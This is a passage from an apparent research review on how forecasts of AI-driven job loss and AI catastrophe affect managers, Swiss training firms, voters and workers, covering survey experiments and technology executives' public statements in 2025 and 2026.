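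Merritt and colleagues calculated that lower perceived benefits explain about 40 per cent of the fall in adoption plans, and higher perceived risks about 30 per cent. Neither explains much of the fall in staffing intentions, which the researchers thought might reflect a general sense of uncertainty.

The managers did not deny or dismiss the danger, though a psychologist might take their retreat from AI for a defensive response. The narrator had just told them that adopting AI could eliminate their staff's jobs, and avoiding it was the obvious way to prevent that. But one manager's restraint does not stop a competitor from using AI, so a team may still lose its work to a cheaper rival.

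### Training places in Swiss firms

Employers also decide how many newcomers can enter an occupation. Many young people in Switzerland learn a trade as apprentices, working for a firm while they train. In *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, Gschwendt and Schilter (2026) asked recruiters at more than 2,800 Swiss firms how the prospect of automation would affect the number of training places they offered.

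*The Effect of Automation on Firm-Based Training* (Gschwendet, Schilter and Wolter, 2024), a registry entry, describes a design in which each firm would imagine the results of an internal analysis. The analysis would predict no change for two, four or six years, after which machines would take over 20, 40 or 60 per cent of a trained specialist's tasks. Each firm would consider three of the nine combinations of delay and share, chosen at random, and state by what percentage it would cut the apprenticeships it was offering that year.

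Firms planned larger cuts when they expected machines to take over more tasks and when the change would come sooner. Timing matters because a Swiss apprenticeship usually lasts three or four years. An apprentice who starts today would still be training if the change came in two years, but could give the firm two or three years of skilled work first if it came in six.

The cuts were deeper in large firms and in occupations that involve more routine work or are more exposed to AI. The registry entry suggests one reason why large firms cut more. Some firms profit from apprentices' work during training, while others, often small ones, lose money during training and recover it by keeping the apprentice afterwards. The researchers expected firms that profit during training to cut more. Small firms also have less room to adjust, since a firm with one apprentice cannot cut 20 per cent of its places.

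Firms might cut training because they expect to need fewer specialists, or they might cut it despite still needing specialists. Gschwendt and Schilter call the second case an erosion of the training pipeline. It accounted for less than a third of the average cut in training, but for substantially more when machines would take over a large share of tasks.

Recruiters had to treat automation as settled in the scenarios, so their answers show what firms say they would do if they believed a warning, not whether a warning would convince them. Recruiters who considered three scenarios in a row may also have felt that their answers should differ.

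Evidence on what firms have done is mixed. In *Artificial intelligence adoption and workplace training*, Muehlemann followed German workplaces from 2019 to 2023. Among those that trained apprentices, the ones that adopted AI and kept using it took on 14 per cent more new apprentices. But most of that period came before ChatGPT, and growing firms may both buy AI and recruit apprentices. Less encouragingly for workers such as clerks, spending on training for existing staff shifted towards highly skilled employees.

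Reuters' *Fewer job offers for junior roles due to AI, Swiss study shows* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 7.3 million Swiss job advertisements. The share of advertisements for entry-level roles was 32 per cent lower in 2025 than the average for 2019 to 2022. Firms may have already automated junior work, expected to automate it, or hired fewer beginners for other reasons.

For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy in the summer of 2026. Most expected AI to have no effect on their hiring over the next two years, but 31.3 per cent expected it to reduce entry-level hiring and only 5.5 per cent expected an increase. For experienced staff, the shares were 24.9 and 10.1 per cent. Among firms whose revenue was falling and likely to fall further, 42 per cent expected to hire fewer beginners because of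 AI. Some of these firms may be blaming AI for cuts they would make anyway.

### Why some planned training and others retreated

The message to tax advisers contained no forecast of job losses. Owners learned from a score that software could do more of their clerks' work than they had thought. This was largely good news for the owners, but a clerk who sees the same score learns that her skills may lose value. The displacement video, by contrast, presented AI as a danger to the viewer's own team.

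This difference in tone can't be the whole explanation, because the productivity video was also good news but did not raise managers' plans to adopt AI. The tax advisers' information was more specific. It corrected an estimate they had just made about their own trade, whereas the video gave general results from programming, writing and customer service. The managers also had less to learn, since about three-quarters said their teams used AI at least a few times a week, while more than two-thirds of the smallest tax firms never used generative AI.

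The two groups also had different interests. A tax adviser who owns the firm keeps the profit when a clerk serves more clients. The managers were on average about three levels below the top of their organisations, and roughly one in twenty was an executive. Nearly half said that head office made technology decisions entirely or mostly without their team. A manager in that position may gain little from doing the same work with fewer people, and could lose staff, influence or her job.

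But the displacement video had a similar effect on managers with different amounts of authority, which suggests that its content mattered more than their position. The comparison is limited because only about 6 per cent of the managers were self-employed. Showing both messages to owners and to employed managers would be a better test.

The researchers in each study could also detect only the responses they asked about. Merritt and colleagues did not ask managers whether they would train their staff, so some who drew back from AI may also have wanted to offer training. The Swiss researchers asked about new apprentices but not about courses for existing employees. The tax advisers answered questions about hiring in general, so an owner who planned courses for existing clerks may also have decided not to take on an apprentice. The studies may therefore disagree less than their headline results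 suggest.

### The firm's preparation and the worker's

A firm and its workers don't always face the same loss, so a step that prepares one may not prepare the other. Sending a clerk on a course can help both, especially if she earns a certificate that other employers recognise. Buying AI tools prepares the firm, but it helps the clerk only if she learns to use them and keeps her job. A hiring freeze may spare the firm and its current staff from layoffs later, but it leaves fewer openings for people looking for work.

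Apprenticeships show the conflict most clearly. Suppose training an apprentice costs a firm 20,000, and saves it 50,000 if it still needs its own specialist in three years. Under the cost-loss rule, the firm should offer the apprenticeship if the chance of needing a specialist is above 40 per cent (20,000 / 50,000). If a forecast of automation lowers that chance from 60 to 30 per cent, the firm should cancel the apprenticeship.

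Now suppose ten firms reach the same conclusion. Together they will need three specialists on average, but they will have trained none. If their needs are independent, training three would cost 60,000 and save the group about 120,000. But no firm has a reason to pay for one of the three, because its apprentice will probably work for another firm. A more accurate forecast would not solve this problem, but a public subsidy or a shared training fund could.

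Cutting apprenticeships does not always harm young people. If an occupation is shrinking, someone who cannot find an apprenticeship in it may be better off learning another trade, as long as that trade has a place for them. Most of the average cut in the Swiss experiment reflected lower expected demand for the occupation, so the cut might have steered some people away from skills they could not sell. The harm is clearest where firms will still need specialists but nobody trains them.

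Employers who act on a warning can also cause part of the harm it describes. The Swiss firms said they would cut apprenticeships this year because of automation that was two to six years away. If many employers do this, jobs for beginners will disappear before machines can do the work. A forecast that AI will hurt young workers could then seem to come true early, even if it was wrong about the technology.

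Firms might keep some entry-level places by changing what beginners do. Rost and Stephany asked managers to imagine a lasting need for extra help with entry-level work. They randomly varied whether managers at each firm were told that the work involved standardised tasks, such as maintaining data, or complex tasks requiring judgement, such as handling complicated customer enquiries. On a scale from 1 to 5, managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring a beginner averaged 3.2 for the standardised tasks and about half a point less for the complex ones. Firms could therefore give trainees more complex work, but beginners have traditionally learned to do it by starting with the simple tasks that managers are most willing to give to AI.

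## The public told about transformative AI and catastrophe: dates, fear and hope

If no single firm has a reason to pay for training that its whole trade needs, a government could pay instead. Governments act partly on what voters want, so messages about AI that change what voters want could also change what governments do. Several research teams have given people messages about AI in general, rather than about their own jobs, and asked how worried they were and what politicians should do.

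### Putting a date on the threat

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults about "transformative AI". Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One group read that this would happen in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. A control group was given no date. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry about job loss, and said which policies they supported.

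The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the three forecasts, taken together, raised concern about technological unemployment, but nearer dates generally did not raise it more than distant ones. None of the forecasts changed support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that when each forecast was considered separately, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss.

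This seems backwards, since a harm two years away ought to be more worrying than one 36 years away. Menon and Zhang suggested that people may have found the distant date more credible, but they did not test whether this made the difference. Their explanation is plausible, because a nurse who read in March 2024 that machines might replace her by 2026 could have seen little sign of it on her ward. But there is some evidence against it. In the US survey reported in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), the median forecast for artificial general intelligence was only two years away, so many Americans evidently found an early date believable, though they may still have doubted that hospitals would replace nurses that quickly.

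Chance could also explain the result. If the four groups were about the same size, each had around 610 people, probably too few to detect differences between groups smaller than about 0.16 standard deviations. A significant effect for 2060 and a non-significant one for 2026 therefore don't show that the later date worried people more. According to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, the question was about losing a job within the next decade. A forecast for 2060 gives people little reason to worry about the next ten years, so respondents may have reacted more to the description of machines replacing teachers and nurses than to the date.

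The lack of effect on policy is less surprising. The forecasts described a threat but, as far as the published accounts show, gave no reason to think that retraining or a basic income would help. In protection motivation theory's terms, they raised perceived threat but not response efficacy.

The result may not hold today. AI systems are far more capable than they were in March 2024, so a forecast of large job losses within two years may now sound more credible. But 2026 is nearly over and hospitals and schools still employ nurses and teachers, so people who remember such forecasts may see them as false alarms. Repeating the experiment with new dates would show which effect is stronger.

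Making a risk feel close has had uneven effects on support for other policies too. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), participants wrote a story with an AI system about how a cut in science funding or a cyberattack on satellites would affect their own lives. Compared with reading an expert's story on the same subject, this made the risk feel closer by almost the same amount in both experiments (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). Support for public action rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, though part of this gap may be due to differences in the policy questions used. People who knew little about science funding changed their views more than people who knew a lot, so a message about AI and jobs may have less effect now that most people have heard many such messages.

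### A percentage for each sector

Warnings about AI often include a number, and breaking it down can change how threatening it seems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information*, ran seven online experiments in China with about 260 to 320 participants each. In most of them, everyone read a fictional forecast that AI would replace 58 per cent of human jobs by 2033. Some then read a list of the sectors that would lose jobs, such as logistics, sales and financial management. Others read the same list with a percentage for each sector, such as 8 per cent for logistics and 7 per cent for financial management, which together added up to 58.

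People who saw the percentages felt less threatened by AI in all seven experiments. In the six with reported averages, the difference was 0.4 to 0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 7. They also thought large-scale unemployment was less likely. In one experiment, the group shown percentages read a slightly worse forecast, of 59 per cent, but still put the likelihood at 57 out of 100, compared with 62 in the group shown a list without percentages.

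Wu and colleagues think that people who see a list of sectors without percentages treat each sector as further evidence that the forecast is right, whereas people who see the percentages average them. Seven figures of around 8 per cent feel like a small risk, although they add up to 58 per cent. The small size of the figures can't be the only reason, since the effect remained when the researchers used just two categories, with 28 and 30 per cent.

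Readers may also have misunderstood what the percentages meant. An accounts clerk who sees "7 per cent" beside financial management could easily take it as her own chance of losing her job. But suppose that ten of every hundred jobs are in finance, and that 58 of the hundred will be lost, including 7 in finance. Her risk is then 70 per cent. To inform her, a forecaster should give the share of jobs like hers that will be lost. Respondents in the Miami hurricane experiment may have misread the chance of landfall in a similar way.

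The measure of threat was also rather broad. It included statements about AI endangering human safety and challenging the essence of humanity, so it captured more than fear of unemployment. The final experiment came closer to measuring preparation by asking participants which occupations they would recommend to a friend or relative looking for work. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had seen percentages rated occupations highly exposed to AI, such as administrative clerk, at 3.70, compared with 3.17 among those who had seen the bare list. Both groups still preferred less exposed occupations, such as interior design, but this preference was much weaker among those who had seen percentages. If the forecast were right, the percentages would have led people to give slightly worse advice. But the advice was hypothetical, and feeling less threatened did not explain the difference.

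### Politicians' statements in three countries

A much larger experiment directly compared alarming and reassuring messages. In October and early November 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). They randomly assigned people to read one of three statements about automation and AI by a fictional politician, or no statement. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The third statement balanced the two views.

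| Outcome | No statement | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want politicians to intervene | 64% | −2.6 points | +4.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Give job losses as an argument | – | −2.9 points | +5.5 points | +12.1 points |
| Willing to sign a petition | 45% | −3.0 points | −3.5 points | No clear change |

The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention and the optimistic statement lowered it, leaving a gap of about nine percentage points between the two groups. This is better evidence that reassurance can weaken public preparation than the experiments on workers provide. However, the optimistic statement lowered demand only among people who had been pessimistic beforehand.

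"Intervention" could mean many things, though, including subsidies for AI. When respondents chose from a list of policies, all three statements raised support for redistribution by similar amounts. They had similar effects on support for education and training, but those effects were only borderline statistically significant. The optimistic statement worked about as well as the pessimistic one, so simply thinking about the subject may have made people want these policies more. As in Arntz and colleagues' experiment, the statements changed people's views of the economy but did not make them think their own jobs were at greater risk.

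Respondents could choose an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org and receive a link to it at the end of the survey. The alarming statement did not make people more willing to sign, while the optimistic and balanced statements made them less willing. Battiston and colleagues concluded that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but their results support this only for the two statements that contained good news.

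About 43 per cent of all respondents said they would sign, but only about 3 per cent did, even though signing was free and took a minute or two. The researchers could not link the signatures to the statements people had read, so the figures in the table show only people's stated willingness to sign.

The effects on policy views also faded. About two months later, the team surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again and found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention. With around 750 people per group, this follow-up could have missed an effect of a few points, but it would probably have detected a gap as large as the original nine points. The US election and the collapse of Germany's government took place between the two surveys and may have made people forget the statements. But a worker who reads one alarming article will also read other news, so a single message may seldom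 have a lasting effect on what she wants from government.

### Fear, hope and confidence in regulation

Other messages concern existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna tested whether people respond better to a frightening or a hopeful account of this risk, and posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users already worry about the subject. The experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a version of an article explaining that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One version emphasized the dangers, another emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The control group read no article.

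The frightening article raised perceived risk most, followed by the mixed and then the hopeful version. Among people who read the frightening article, 9 per cent rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Readers found it less credible than the other articles, which offset part of its effect. This gives some support to Menon and Zhang's idea that a message can be too alarming to believe.

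Participants then said whether they would support a federal agency to regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support. Average support was highest for the hopeful version, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. The less frightening article did not win noticeably less support, but the study doesn't show that hope works better than fear.

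The hopeful article may have led to about as much support for regulation as the frightening one because its readers had more confidence that regulation would work. People who had this confidence were more likely to support regulation, as were people who felt more afraid, so the hopeful article could make up for causing less fear. It described the same catastrophe without playing down the threat, then gave readers a reason to think that people could prevent it.

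The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the articles raised support. Johanna randomised the articles but not people's beliefs about whether regulation works, and someone who already favours regulation is likely to say that it does. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) has a similar limitation. In its survey, people's support for legal requirements depended heavily on whether they thought existing EU rules went far enough. That suggests people judge policies as well as react to the threat, but someone can think present rules are inadequate without believing that better ones would succeed.

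Support for a six-month pause in some AI development followed a different pattern. The frightening article raised it most, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to support it. A pause may appeal mainly to people who see no other protection, while an article about promising safety work suggests that developers can continue. Campaigners therefore can't assume that a message that increases support for regulation will also increase support for a pause. Johanna advised caution about all the results, having tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article of each kind, so something other than tone may have caused the differences.

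### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to find which subjects and messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

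Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about extinction scored lowest. Extinction did somewhat better among people aged 18 to 24, but still ranked fourth of the six themes.

The paper comes from people who want to mobilise the public. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and it argues that pressure over everyday harms could lead to laws that also reduce catastrophic risks. That is a reason to check what the ranking measures, though it doesn't make the ranking invalid. Forced choices show which message people prefer, but one message has to win even if none would get anyone to act. The study had no control group and gave nobody the chance to sign a petition. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could change the order of the themes. Mental health scored low largely because of one line about an AI therapist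 that made its user doubt what was real.

Battiston and colleagues did ask people whether they would sign something, and a pessimistic statement about jobs left their willingness unchanged. People may therefore find jobs the most compelling subject without being moved to political action by it. Trippenbach and colleagues heard a possible reason in focus groups. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who thinks this way may still prepare, but will not press for the public training that less fortunate workers need.

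Trippenbach and colleagues explain the failure of extinction messages by citing research showing that people avoid reminders of their own death, but they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this defensive response for AI. The Oxford experiment gives some reason to doubt the explanation. Its frightening article raised perceived risk and also made people slightly more inclined to look for information and talk about the subject, which would be unexpected if most of them were avoiding it. The two studies are compatible if extinction messages have some effect but a weaker one than messages about jobs.

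### Whether catastrophe distracts from present harms

Some critics also object that talk of extinction may draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right, a clerk who hears a lot about superintelligence might think less about the software her employer is installing.

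Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. The participants lived in the United States and Britain, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. They read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, such as biased decisions and job losses. Participants worried much more about these present harms throughout.

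This is good evidence that a frightening headline about extinction does not make the average reader complacent about work. But people answering a questionnaire can rate every risk as serious, because their rating of one doesn't limit their ratings of the others. Newspapers have limited space and governments have limited money, so a focus on catastrophe could still reduce the coverage and funding that present harms receive. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

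*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the institutional version of the argument into two steps. Critics must show that talk of existential risk has effects such as increasing investment in AI or making technology executives more prominent, and then that those effects distract from present harms. Both steps can be challenged. For example, ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the concern about extinction, and more investment need not make anyone neglect bias or job losses. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible when speakers discuss only future systems and explicitly play down current harms, but headlines that merely mention a catastrophe do not test that case.

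### An audience at Harvard

Most of these messages took a minute or two to read, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied people who spent about an hour on the subject. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. He then had a longer conversation with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments, and afterward the audience asked questions.

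Of about 180 people who came, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose by about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but respondents were choosing between broad ranges, and this was a move of only one range.

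Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers may have had more to learn, or they may have been less able to spot weaknesses in the argument.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent in a 2023 poll of US voters. There was no control group, and attendees may have felt some pressure, even when answering anonymously, to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the researchers. The survey is some evidence that a long discussion can change the minds of interested newcomers, but it offers little guidance about people who would never have come.

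### Whether alarm made people fatalistic

None of these studies directly measured fatalism. The Oxford experiment came closest, because participants said whether they thought regulation would be effective. A person who thinks it would fail may be fatalistic or may prefer another policy, such as a pause. Menon and Zhang, Wu and colleagues, and Hoes and Gilardi focused on worry, perceived threat and policy views. Battiston and colleagues recorded willingness to sign a petition, but people decline to sign for many reasons besides hopelessness.

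Some of the results still bear on whether near dates make people fatalistic. If a date as near as 2026 had convinced people that there was no time to adapt, support for funding retraining might have fallen, but it did not. Support for government programmes is an imperfect test, though, because people can be fatalistic about their own careers and still want politicians to act. A clerk who has given up on finding other work, for example, might want a basic income because she thinks retraining is useless.

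At Harvard, agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent, even as estimates of the danger increased. People who thought disaster was inevitable would have little reason to agree. But respondents were told to estimate the danger assuming that nobody intervened, so someone who answered 70 per cent could still believe that intervention would work. Workers who hear that AI will take nearly every job whatever anyone does are not offered that possibility, and the COVID-19 experiment suggests that a threat which seems total can make modest precautions look pointless. To test this for AI, researchers would have to vary how complete and how avoidable the predicted job losses are, and then ask people whether they or their government could make a difference.

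## Technology executives on jobs, 2025 to 2026: from alarm to reassurance

The experiments on public opinion each reached a few thousand people. In 2025 and 2026, the heads of large AI companies gave similar messages about jobs to a far larger audience. Some warned of mass unemployment and others dismissed the warnings. By the summer of 2026, newspapers were reporting that executives had become more cheerful. Nobody assigned these messages at random, so their effects are harder to measure, but these were the messages that workers, employers and governments had to act on.

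### The warning of May 2025 and the replies

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he wanted AI companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" the danger, because most people did not know it was coming.

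"The first step is warn," Amodei said. Axios listed further steps, drawn from conversations with Anthropic and others. They included briefing members of Congress, teaching workers how AI could help with their current tasks, and debating retraining programmes. Amodei suggested that AI companies might give the government about 3 per cent of their revenue from each use of a model to redistribute. An accounts clerk who read the interview would have learned that she should think about her career and learn the software, but not which career to consider or how to enter it.

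David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied in June that he did not expect 20 per cent unemployment, because AI could replace parts of a job more easily than a whole one. He blamed a "doomer cult" for exaggerating the losses. But he accepted that some students and workers would need retraining, Struyk reports in *Trump AI czar hits back at ‘doomer cult’ and mass-unemployment fears*.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said in July that "scaring people goes too far". In Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario*, he granted that Amodei would be right if people had no new ideas, since more productive firms would then need fewer workers. But he argued that people had always used higher productivity to do more. He said that some workers would lose their jobs, that more jobs would appear, and that office workers should prepare by learning to use AI.

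Huang's argument holds only if people, rather than AI, do the new work. Farm workers displaced by machines could move to factories and offices because farm machines could not do those jobs. Amodei fears that AI is a general substitute for human labour, which could do much of the new work too. The history of machines with narrower uses is limited evidence about whether that will happen.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has been both reassuring and alarming about jobs. Fortune (2025) reports that in August 2025 he said it was probably the most exciting time ever to start a career. But according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely*, he spent much of the year before he changed his mind in 2026 saying that customer service jobs would soon be "totally, totally gone".

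### Matt Shumer and February 2020

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company, published an essay that compared the moment with February 2020, the last weeks before COVID-19 disrupted daily life. QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), a repost of a magazine article, reports 73 million views after two days, based on the social network X's own unreliable figures.

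In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) told readers that AI already did the technical part of his job and that work in law, finance and accounting would be next. He cited Amodei as predicting that AI "will" eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, although Amodei had said "could".

Shumer gave workers much more to do than Amodei had. He advised them to pay about $20 a month for the best AI system, try it on their real work, build up savings and be careful about new debt. He also advised them to spend an hour a day experimenting for six months. That comes to about 180 hours, more than the 120-hour courses that German workers were asked about in the automatability survey.

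Some of his other statements make the advice less encouraging. "Whatever you retrain for, it's improving at that too," he wrote, which lowers response efficacy, the belief that retraining would help. He also said that the advantage of knowing AI well would disappear once everybody caught up. A clerk who follows his advice may therefore get ahead of her colleagues, but the department as a whole cannot protect itself this way. Savings, however, help her whatever her colleagues do.

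In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing he got right*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed with the writer they were responding to that AI could do long and complex tasks very fast, but called his tone and conclusions irresponsible. A few weeks earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had cautioned against one kind of alarm, the belief that doom is inevitable, which he called both false and self-fulfilling. This is much the same as the worry that alarming messages make people fatalistic.

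Shumer's opening comparison with February 2020 is more useful for showing how people dismiss early warnings than for predicting how quickly AI will affect jobs. In 2020, events proved the doubters wrong within weeks. Shumer thought AI capable of massive disruption could exist by the end of 2026, but he expected its effects to take some time to spread through the economy. Ten months later, there had been no drop in employment like that of spring 2020. This is consistent with his forecast, but not with the speed his comparison suggests.

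### What changed in 2026

On 5 May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful when he appeared beside Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a British economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased total demand for coal. Amodei said that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, people will do the other 10 per cent and become about ten times as productive.

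Whether workers keep their jobs depends on demand. Suppose software does 90 per cent of an accounts clerk's work, so that she can handle ten times as many accounts. Her firm needs all its clerks only if it gets ten times as much work. If lower prices bring in four times as much, it needs 40 per cent of them. New demand also takes time to appear. Amodei added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause a "big disruption".

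Altman went further on 26 May. He told an Australian conference that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong". Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026) reports that he no longer expected a jobs apocalypse, although he said the risk might still prove real. He thought he had underestimated how much people value dealing with other people, and said he had gone back to answering some of his own messages. He cited no employment figures, and a clerk who matches invoices to payments may have too little contact with people for that preference to protect her job.

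The same week, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said at a Vatican conference that there was a real possibility of AI displacing labour on a very large scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*.

In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that his warnings were meant to give policymakers and companies the best chance to adapt, and that he was not trying to be a "prophet of doom". He still saw a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss. He also rejected the idea that AI needed better marketing, because he thought people were right to be worried.

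A retreat from alarm therefore describes Altman better than Amodei, who changed his emphasis for about a month. On 25 November, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) still reported Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs. In December, EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* reported his view that risks to employment could affect how quickly the United States introduces AI, and his opposition to a unilateral pause by the American industry.

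Huang was often answering a larger claim than Amodei had made. Amodei had spoken of AI wiping out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) reports that Huang called the idea of AI wiping out half of all jobs "ridiculous". In September he dismissed the idea that all jobs would go, according to IANS's *AI will not wipe out jobs* (2026). Huang could be right about jobs in general, and entry-level workers such as junior accountants could still face the losses Amodei was worried about.

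### What the messages asked people to do

| Message | Expected effect on jobs | Action for workers | Action for governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | Could remove half of entry-level white-collar jobs in 1 to 5 years | Think about career, learn how AI can help | Warn the public, debate retraining and a tax on AI revenue |
| Sacks, June 2025 | No giant wave of unemployment | Some retraining | Do not try to hold AI back |
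| Huang, July 2025 | Some losses, more new jobs | Learn to use AI | None specific to jobs |
| Shumer, February 2026 | Large disruption to all screen-based work | Practise with AI daily, save, limit debt | None |
| Altman, May 2026 | No "jobs apocalypse", though some risk remains | None | None |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Lasting job loss is possible | None specific | Better statistics, wage insurance, training grants, income support if needed |

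Amodei, Huang and Shumer all recommended learning to use AI, although they disagreed about how many jobs would survive. A clerk can therefore take that step without deciding who is right. The disagreement matters more for steps that are worthwhile only if job losses are large, such as leaving an occupation or building up a year's savings.

Whether Huang or Amodei is right matters most for governments. If Huang is right, ordinary unemployment benefits and some retraining may be enough. If Amodei is right, a government may need to pay incomes to people who cannot find work, and passing the laws and building the payment systems would take years.

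### The messengers' interests

Critics accused Amodei of "doom marketing", and the suspicion is reasonable. Employers will pay a lot for a system that can replace junior staff, and Amodei had spent the day of the Axios interview on stage promoting what Claude could do. Shumer also works in the industry and invited readers to follow his account for advice on the best models, but the two products he recommended belonged to other companies.

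Reassurance can sell AI just as well as alarm can. Nvidia benefits if voters and regulators don't try to slow data centre construction. Sacks served an administration that was trying to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Altman revised his forecast. IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), a Chinese news item, cites a Business Insider report that linked the industry's softer tone to such plans.

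凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal article, includes two explanations from MIT economist David Autor for executives' change in tone. Executives may have noticed that the labour market was not collapsing, or realised that it is bad business to say a great new product will destroy the economy, or both.

There is also some evidence that each side is sincere. Amodei proposed a tax on his own company and spoke about lasting job loss again in June, when it would have been easier to say nothing. Altman publicly admitted that his intuitions had been wrong. Huang has been consistently optimistic, but has always conceded that some people will lose their jobs. Still, workers can't tell from the executives' motives whose forecast is more accurate.

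### What workers believed

In December 2024, before the warnings, only 5 per cent of American workers surveyed were worried about losing their own jobs to AI, according to the Boston Fed's *Shaping the Future of Work*. Far more Americans already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs overall. Struyk, writing only days after Amodei's interview, cited a Pew survey in which nearly two in three adults expected this to happen over 20 years, so the interview can have had little influence on that belief.

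Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 American workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 per cent. This is not comparable with the Boston figure of 5 per cent, which is a share of workers, not an average probability. Hartley and colleagues put the question to the whole sample only in March 2026, and before that only to people who used AI at work, so their survey gives no trend for workers as a whole.

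Workers' estimates also varied widely. Among those who did not use AI in their jobs, 53 per cent put the chance below 5 per cent, so a fairly small number of very worried people must have raised the average. If a course is worth its cost to anyone whose risk is above 15 per cent, as in the earlier example of the clerk, a worker with the average estimate should enrol, but about half of those who don't use AI would see no reason to.

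Twenty per cent is high for a single cause. In 2024 American workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13 per cent, which comes to about 24 per cent over two years if the risk stays the same. Workers may now attribute most of the job loss they expect to AI, or they may expect more job loss than before. Some may also have given a high figure because the question drew their attention to one alarming cause.

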